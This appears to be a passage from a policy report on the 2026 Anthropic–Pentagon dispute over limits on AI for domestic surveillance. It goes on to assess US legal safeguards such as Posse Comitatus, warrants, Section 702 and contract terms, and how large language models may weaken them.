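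At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or use an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to force it to supply Claude without the bans. Together, the threats treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

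The supply-chain label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Hegseth used two laws, one of which Congress passed because it feared attacks through a global technology industry. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government thus turned a legal power designed for foreign enemies, but no military software, against an American company in a dispute partly about domestic surveillance.

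### "An active military conflict"

Anthropic sued in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under the second law.

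In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit explained the refusal by weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". The April order doesn't name the conflict, but the war with Iran had begun on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures.

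This is the clearest case in the American record of a foreign war weakening a limit on domestic use. One of the two disputed bans, on surveillance of Americans at home, had no obvious bearing on the fighting. But the judges considered the contract as a whole, so the military's need for AI abroad counted against that ban too. The order fits the finding by Epstein and colleagues that rights claims do worse at the Supreme Court in wartime, although a single order can't confirm a statistical pattern.

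The judges might have reached the same result without the war. They also gave reasons unrelated to it, including the usual deference to the government on national security and the collapse of trust between the two sides. They were deciding only whether to suspend the designation while the case continued, and they said Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges".

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

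Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one, on 25 September. The rulings differ partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | San Francisco, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covering national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covering agencies' information technology |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
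| Was Anthropic a risk? | No: it could not reach or change a model once the military had it | Yes: its built-in restrictions had blocked tasks for government users |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The courts also read the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit stressed that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In Lin's account, the main such incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also relied on a recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin found it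 undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The August ruling is persuasive about motive. A government that feared sabotage would probably not have threatened to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it, or discussed using the company's newest model, Mythos, weeks later. The September majority had the stronger argument about the statute, because "any person" is much broader than "an adversary". The majority also worried that, even without sabotage, an AI model with built-in limits might stop working in the middle of an operation. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

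But the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, a defence secretary could exclude almost any AI supplier. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case and complained of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower kind of threat. The court had not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

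Anthropic could win both lawsuits and still have no influence over what the military does with AI at home. The Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It expected to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI to search Americans' data.

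### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It was one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's classified-network deals in May.

OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes, but within days, after criticism, the company added wording that rules out "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of US persons. The wording also states that the department understands this limit to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. On paper, this comes close to what Anthropic wanted and directly addresses the use of personal data bought from brokers.

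The word "intentionally" leaves room for a search aimed at foreigners that also collects Americans' records. "US persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so the limit gives much less protection to students on visas or people without legal status, who are the main targets of immigration enforcement. Enforcing a contract also depends on someone noticing a breach. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he runs a competing company that had just lost the Pentagon's business.

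OpenAI's wording also suggests that Pentagon officials were not determined to use LLMs on purchased data about Americans, since they probably would not have agreed to it otherwise. They more likely fought with Anthropic because they objected to a supplier that argued in public and wanted a say in exceptions. Their intentions leave open what a later official might do with a contract that permits every lawful use.

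Presidential policy can set such limits as well as contracts. A framework is due to follow the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security. President Biden's framework of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. A useful test of the new framework is whether it keeps that ban and covers purchased data. Even a strict rule would be fairly easy to undo, because a president can replace a predecessor's memorandum without a vote in Congress.

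### Iran, China or reasons closer to home

The war with Iran cannot have caused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted AI, which the department made in autumn 2025 and Hegseth turned into a general rule seven weeks before the war started. Officials may have been preparing for a war, but the DIA began buying location data in about 2018, and the Pentagon defended such purchases under presidents of both parties.

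Rivalry with China fits the timing better because it has lasted throughout the period. It also gives the military a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, which could explain why Hegseth wanted no restrictions on weapons. It explains much less about surveillance, since a ban on watching Americans would not have delayed any weapon. The Pentagon may simply have opposed all supplier restrictions on principle, in which case it rejected the surveillance ban mostly for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

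Iran does pose some danger inside the United States. In March 2025 a New York jury convicted two men of plotting to murder Masih Alinejad, an Iranian-American journalist, on behalf of Iran. If an agency used AI to search for people working with such plotters, the foreign threat would be a genuine cause of AI's domestic use.

Most documented uses of AI at home have targeted people with no alleged link to a foreign adversary. ICE uses its tools to find people to deport, few of whom are alleged to have any connection to Iran or China. The government describes illegal immigration as a security threat, but this report counts it as an internal one. Demand for these tools would exist without a foreign war, as it did a decade ago, when ICE was already using Palantir. Police in the German state of Hesse bought a version of Palantir's software before Germany began to worry about Russian drones, which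 suggests that agencies buy it because it is useful to them.

A claimed foreign link can combine the two kinds of motive. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He argued that the gang was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. American intelligence agencies concluded the next month that Venezuela's government probably was not directing the gang. AI played no known part, but the administration used a claimed external threat to justify domestic enforcement when most of its own analysts doubted the gang's link to Venezuela's government.

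AI played a part in the State Department's search for foreign students to expel. In March 2025, Axios reported that the department would use AI to find students who appeared to support Hamas and revoke their visas. The ACLU and CDT describe this as a hunt for disfavoured speech. A government may refuse visas to members of Hamas, a terrorist organisation with foreign backers, but a program that searches posts for sympathy will also find people who object to the war in Gaza and have no contact with Hamas. The targets were in the United States, their link to a foreign threat was mostly their opinions, and the search began a year before the war with Iran. The foreign threat therefore looks more like a pretext than a cause. However, the department is civilian and its tools had no known military origin.

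The Trump administration has acted against the American left in a similar way. In September 2025 Trump declared antifa, a loose movement of militant left-wing activists, a domestic terrorist organisation. American law has no procedure for designating a purely domestic group, so the label created few new powers. In November the State Department designated four European groups that it linked to antifa as foreign terrorist organisations, which the law does allow. Knowingly giving these groups money, services or other "material support" is a serious crime, so investigators now have a reason to look for Americans connected to them.

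An LLM could find such connections with little effort, for example by listing everyone who had shared one of the groups' slogans or donated to the same legal fund. Many people on the list would never have heard of the European group. No agency is publicly known to have run this kind of search. FISA's protection for speech would not prevent it, because that protection applies to orders under the Act, and an analyst does not need an order to search posts and purchased records.

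## Which safeguards slowed the move, and which failed?

Most safeguards apply only in specific circumstances. FISA's protection for speech applies when an agency asks for a court order, a warrant rule applies to searches, the Posse Comitatus Act applies to soldiers who enforce the law, and a supplier's conditions apply to whoever signs the contract. An agency that can get the same result in a way the rule doesn't cover doesn't have to break it. Each of the seven safeguards below has stopped something, often late, but officials have found a way around every one.

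### Keeping soldiers out of police work

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the armed services "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The biggest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. According to Angeloni and Tremitiere, the Posse Comitatus Act also binds National Guard members once the president "federalises" them, which puts them under the Pentagon's command. Federalising the Guard therefore gives a president more soldiers but, on paper, restricts what they may do.

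Events in Los Angeles in June 2025 tested the rule that federalised troops cannot enforce the law. Protests against immigration raids began on 6 June, and President Trump started federalising the California National Guard the next day. The Pentagon eventually sent about 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines. *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (Breyer, 2025), by the federal judge who tried California's lawsuit, describes how the rule failed. Army planners accepted the rule at the outset, and their training slides listed twelve forbidden activities. The Pentagon then told commanders, at first only by word of mouth, that troops could do four of the twelve (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) while protecting federal property, staff or functions.

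On 10 June an Army representative emailed federal agencies advising them to write "protection" instead of "security" and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance" when they requested troops. Until mid-July, troops accompanied about three-quarters of ICE's enforcement operations in and around Los Angeles. On 18 June more than 300 of them supported about 200 federal agents at a marijuana farm over 140 miles from downtown, where there was no specific threat.

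Breyer ruled on 2 September that the deployment had broken the Act, but the ruling had little practical effect. Only 300 Guard members were still on the mission by then, and an appeals court paused the order, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says* reported. In December Breyer ordered an end to the federalisation, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025).

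Chicago went differently because a judge blocked the National Guard deployment before the troops had started work. The order took effect on 9 October, and the Supreme Court left it in force on 23 December by six votes to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025).

Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* explains the Court's reasoning. Trump had relied on a statute that lets the president federalise the Guard when "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Both sides had assumed that "regular forces" meant civilian law enforcement, but the Court read it as the full-time military. Five justices reasoned that the statute probably applies only where the full-time military could legally enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids. The government argued that the Act was irrelevant because protecting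 federal staff and buildings does not count as enforcing the law. The justices answered that, if so, the government could not rely on a statute about enforcing the law either.

Trump then announced a withdrawal from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but promised to return, perhaps "in a much different and stronger form". He can still invoke the Insurrection Act.

These deployments responded to protests at home, not to a foreign enemy, and did not depend on AI. They matter for AI because the Act limits the use of soldiers much more than the sharing of data. A 1981 law lets the military give police any information it collects during normal training or operations that may bear on a crime. A later amendment directs the military to consider police needs for information when planning those operations. In a case arising from the 1973 occupation of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, a federal judge classed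 aerial reconnaissance as passive help that the Act allowed. An Army analyst who ran drone footage through recognition software and passed the results to police might therefore stay within the Act, while a soldier directing traffic would not.

Visible deployments were also easier to challenge in court. California could sue because everyone could see the soldiers and the governor had lost command of them. People the Army watched in the 1960s lost *Laird v. Tatum* because they could not show specific harm, and people whose records an analyst searches will usually have the same problem.

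### Requiring a law before the tool

Some courts hold that an agency may not use an intrusive tool until the legislature expressly authorises it, which forces the government to argue for the tool in public. Israel's Supreme Court applied this rule in *Ben Meir* about six weeks after the government issued emergency regulations for phone tracing. As far as anyone outside the police knows, the lack of a statute has also, for more than a decade, kept Israeli police from using face recognition in public places.

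Agencies often start a practice first and look for a law that permits it later, as Israeli police did with their number-plate cameras. They can also secretly interpret an old law more broadly. The American government told the FISA court that Section 215 covered everyone's phone records, and nine years passed before an ordinary appeals court disagreed.

A legislature can also pass the law, as the Knesset did in July 2020 and the Bundestag did in November 2026. Requiring legislation may still produce some limits, since the Knesset's law included a minimum number of cases and an expiry date. Germany's constitutional court was slower than Israel's, ruling on police data analysis in Hesse nearly five years after the state had authorised the software.

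### Warrants, and messages the government already has

To get a search warrant, an agency must persuade a judge that it will probably find evidence of a crime. The *Keith* ruling of 1972, which required warrants for wiretaps on domestic groups, helped end the NSA's watch lists within 16 months. But the Pentagon thinks it needs no warrant for data it buys, and the government takes the same view of messages it has already collected.

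The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) traces the main case on stored messages. In September 2011, agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident who was on the way to Pakistan. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only afterwards that some of its evidence came from surveillance under Section 702 of FISA, which needs no warrant.

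In February 2025 a federal trial court became the first court to hold that looking through stored Section 702 messages for a particular American or permanent resident is a separate search that normally requires a warrant. The FISA court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. The trial judge still allowed the evidence, because agents in 2011 had followed approved procedures in good faith. The ruling came more than 13 years after the searches, and an appeal was pending in March 2026.

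CSIS's *Section 702* defends the FISA court's view by arguing that the government needs no warrant to read what it lawfully owns. It gives the example of the FBI getting a suspected tax cheat's returns from the tax authorities. But since 1976 a federal statute has generally required a judge's order before investigators can use someone's tax returns to pursue non-tax crimes, which weakens the analogy. Congress passed that rule without a court requiring it, and could pass a similar one for stored messages.

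### Section 702, which expired and kept running

A sunset clause puts the burden on whoever wants to keep a power. It worked in 2015, when Section 215 lapsed and Congress passed a narrower law the next day. Section 702 is a bigger test, because it produces far more intelligence. Americans' messages enter the system as follows:

1. Each year the FISA court reviews the government's procedures for choosing foreign targets and handling the results. It does not approve the individual targets.
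2. The NSA picks a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful intelligence, and lists that person's email address or phone number.
3. American communications companies must hand over the messages to and from that account.
4. If someone in the United States has written to the target, those messages come too. The agencies call this "incidental" collection.
5. The FBI and other agencies can then search the stored messages, including by an American's name, without a warrant.

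Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' communications it holds. If each target had exchanged messages with five people in the United States, with no overlap, the total would be about 1.75 million people, but the five is only an assumption. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) stress that an American's information is collected only if a target is talking to or about that person. That limit is more reassuring for people with no contacts abroad than for those with family, customers or sources there.

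The FISA court called the FBI's breaches of the search rules "persistent and widespread", Just Security reports. Agents had searched for people arrested at protests and for political donors. When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it wrote stricter approval rules into law. It also barred most FBI searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. The FBI's figures in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* show searches for Americans falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rising to 7,413 in 2025. The true number may be much higher because the FBI has not tracked all its searches, according to Goitein (2026).

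Goitein also points out that the 2024 renewal greatly widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. The deadline therefore led to both tighter rules on searching and a broader power to collect. A sunset clause guarantees a vote, but legislators can use that vote to expand a power as well as to restrict it.

Congress postponed the next deadline, 20 April 2026, to 12 June. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats turned against renewal, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Section 702 expired three and a half months after the war with Iran began. The foreign danger had not passed, but many lawmakers did not trust the person who would be in charge. This resembles Davis and Silver's finding about Americans who distrusted the government after 2001.

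However, collection did not stop. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders last until they expire, and the FISA court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Companies must still comply or risk being held in contempt. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the repeal. This delay sensibly avoids a sudden loss of intelligence during a war, but it also makes the deadline much less of a threat to the agencies.

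If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But it can get around this requirement by relying on executive orders. Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft one, if necessary, to fill the gap. Executive Order 12333 already allows bulk collection abroad without involving a judge. Just Security reports that the NSA once used it to record nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keep the recordings for 30 days.

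Supporters of Section 702 spent November trying to renew it before the new Congress takes office with Democratic majorities in both chambers. The Republican senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a very different law, said that reform had never felt so close (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill and to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. On 18 November negotiators had not settled the question.

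### Searching for Americans without typing a name

The rules on searching Section 702 data depend on an analyst typing a search term, such as a name or email address, to find a particular American. Typing it triggers the restrictions and leaves a record. According to Just Security, an LLM undermines this because it matches meaning instead of exact words. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model can pick out someone without anyone entering that person's name, even if their messages never contain the word "protest".

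The FBI's published count of searches could become misleading, because it could stay at a few thousand a year while a model read the messages of far more Americans.

LLMs also weaken two other limits:

- **Masking.** Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to request it. A model could work out the name from the details in several reports, with no request to log.
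- **Deletion.** Agencies normally have to delete Americans' information after five years unless a senior official finds an intelligence reason to keep it. A model can write plausible reasons by the thousand, and the official may end up signing them in batches.

These problems come from how officials wrote the rules, so better rules could fix some of them. An agency could log every question put to the model and every message the model opened, and treat any answer that identifies an American as a search for that American. These rules would be easier to enforce on software than on people, who can forget to fill in forms. But the public does not know whether any agency follows such rules, because any FISA court decisions about AI remain classified.

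### The bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to demand. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended. In their November letter, the civil society groups asked Congress to close this "data broker loophole", but no such ban was in force in early December 2026.

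The Biden administration opposed the bill partly because foreign adversaries could keep buying the same data. That argument weakened the same month, when Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would write into law limits much like the ones Anthropic wanted, including a ban on the Pentagon using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It has not become law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee instead put a different text into the 2027 defence bill, based mainly on a proposal by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this text would require commanders to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, require the Pentagon to track failures, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear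 weapon. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic proposals.

The weapons rules were probably easier to agree on because several repeat what a Pentagon directive already requires. A real limit on domestic surveillance would require settling the dispute over purchased data. The House version requires less, directing the Pentagon to update its own directive and mostly leaving the details to the department.

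By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). A month later, negotiators from both chambers were working on a final text. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged them to include strong limits.

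The main argument against all these bills is that they would slow the country's defence. FBI Director Kash Patel has said that requiring warrants "in real time" does not fit with protecting Americans. Intelligence officials add that searching for an American's name is often the first step in assessing a threat, before anyone could show probable cause. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. In November three senior officials warned Congress that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad.

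The 60% figure mostly supports collecting foreigners' messages, which a warrant rule for searching Americans' messages would not affect. The FBI's own numbers also weaken the case against such a rule. The FBI cut searches for Americans by 94% between 2022 and 2025 and presents this as an achievement. If most of those searches had been vital, officials would presumably call the cut dangerous, although some of the fall reflects technical changes in how the FBI searches.

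The stronger objection is practical. About 7,400 searches a year is roughly 20 a day, while the FISA court issues only a few hundred individual orders a year. A workable rule would need exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent, such as the targets of a foreign hacking campaign. The court would probably also need more judges.

For AI, the strongest form of the argument is about speed. A statute written in 2026 could badly misdescribe the technology of 2028, and the Pentagon would then have to wait for Congress to amend it. That is a good reason to give AI rules an expiry date, but a weak reason to leave out a ban on watching Americans, because such a ban governs what officials do, whichever model they use.

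### Leaks, refusals and contracts

Public exposure has ended more American surveillance programmes than any court has. But exposure can be slow, as it was with SHAMROCK, and its effect wears off. South Korea's military counter-intelligence command was watching civilians again in 2014, 24 years after the 1990 scandal over its surveillance.

Refusal from inside the security services is the only safeguard that has worked within hours. On the night of martial law in Seoul, counter-intelligence teams stalled on their way to the election servers. But an elected government can overrule a reluctant agency, as Israel's government did with the Shin Bet in July 2020.

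Los Angeles shows how superiors can wear down refusal. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops there, objected to a plan for a show of force in MacArthur Park on Father's Day, when it would be full of families. Gregory Bovino, a Border Patrol chief, questioned Sherman's loyalty to the country in response. The operation went ahead three weeks later, with the troops' vehicles around the edge of the park. The troops had orders to report any violation of their rules, but nobody reported one. Their instructions said that the disputed activities were legal, and soldiers are unlikely to refuse an order that lawyers have cleared.

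Contract limits take effect as soon as both sides sign, and last as long as the supplier is hard to replace. The Pentagon could escape Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans because other companies were ready to supply it. ITT likewise refused to hand over telegrams in 1945, but complied once it risked being the only company holding out. A supplier's refusal is much stronger if its competitors also refuse, but they can gain business by agreeing.

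### When fewer people are needed

The Army's domestic programme needed 1,500 agents, and two former soldiers exposed it. If each person who knew about a secret programme had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, a programme with 1,500 people would have about a 78% chance of being exposed within a year. A programme with 15 people and an AI model would have about a 1.5% chance. Real people differ in how likely they are to talk and influence one another, and a single contractor exposed the NSA's phone records programme. But the few people who knew about SHAMROCK kept it secret six times as long as the Army hid its programme.

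The chance that someone will refuse orders also depends on numbers. If a government needs hundreds of soldiers to find and arrest its opponents, any of them can stall, but if it needs only a few analysts, it can choose them for loyalty. The separation of soldiers from police will probably still determine who patrols the streets, but it matters less once the important work is a search that bystanders cannot see.

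The legal safeguards should hold up better because they do not depend on many people taking part. Courts can still require a statute, and an expiry date applies however few people run the programme. But cheaper surveillance removes one reason to let a power lapse, and warrant rules will need new triggers if a model can find people without searching for them by name. Legislatures could also restore some of the human effort that AI removes, for example by requiring a named official to approve the opening of each American's messages by a model.

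| Safeguard | Where it held | Where it failed or officials got round it | Time it took | Does it depend on many people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of missions | Chicago, 2025 | Los Angeles, 2025 | Days in Chicago; over six months in Los Angeles | Yes |
| Explicit statute | Israel's phone tracing, April 2020 | Israeli police number-plate cameras | Six weeks from the first tracing regulations; years for the cameras | No |
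| Warrant | NSA watch lists, after *Keith* | Purchased location data; stored Section 702 messages | 16 months after *Keith*; over 13 years in *Hasbajrami* | Partly, because a search by name triggers it |
| Sunset clause | Section 215, 2015 | Section 702, 2026 | A new law in one day in 2015; nine more months of collection after the 2026 lapse | Partly, because expensive programmes are easier to drop |
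| Exposure and inquiry | US Army surveillance, 1970 | South Korean military counter-intelligence after 1990 | Five years for the Army; 30 for SHAMROCK | Yes |
| Refusal inside agencies | Seoul, December 2024 | Shin Bet contact tracing, July 2020 | Hours | Yes |
| Limits in vendors' contracts | Anthropic's bans, 2024 to early 2026 | The Pentagon's switch to other suppliers | Immediate, but lost within months of the dispute | No, but it needs suppliers who are hard to replace |
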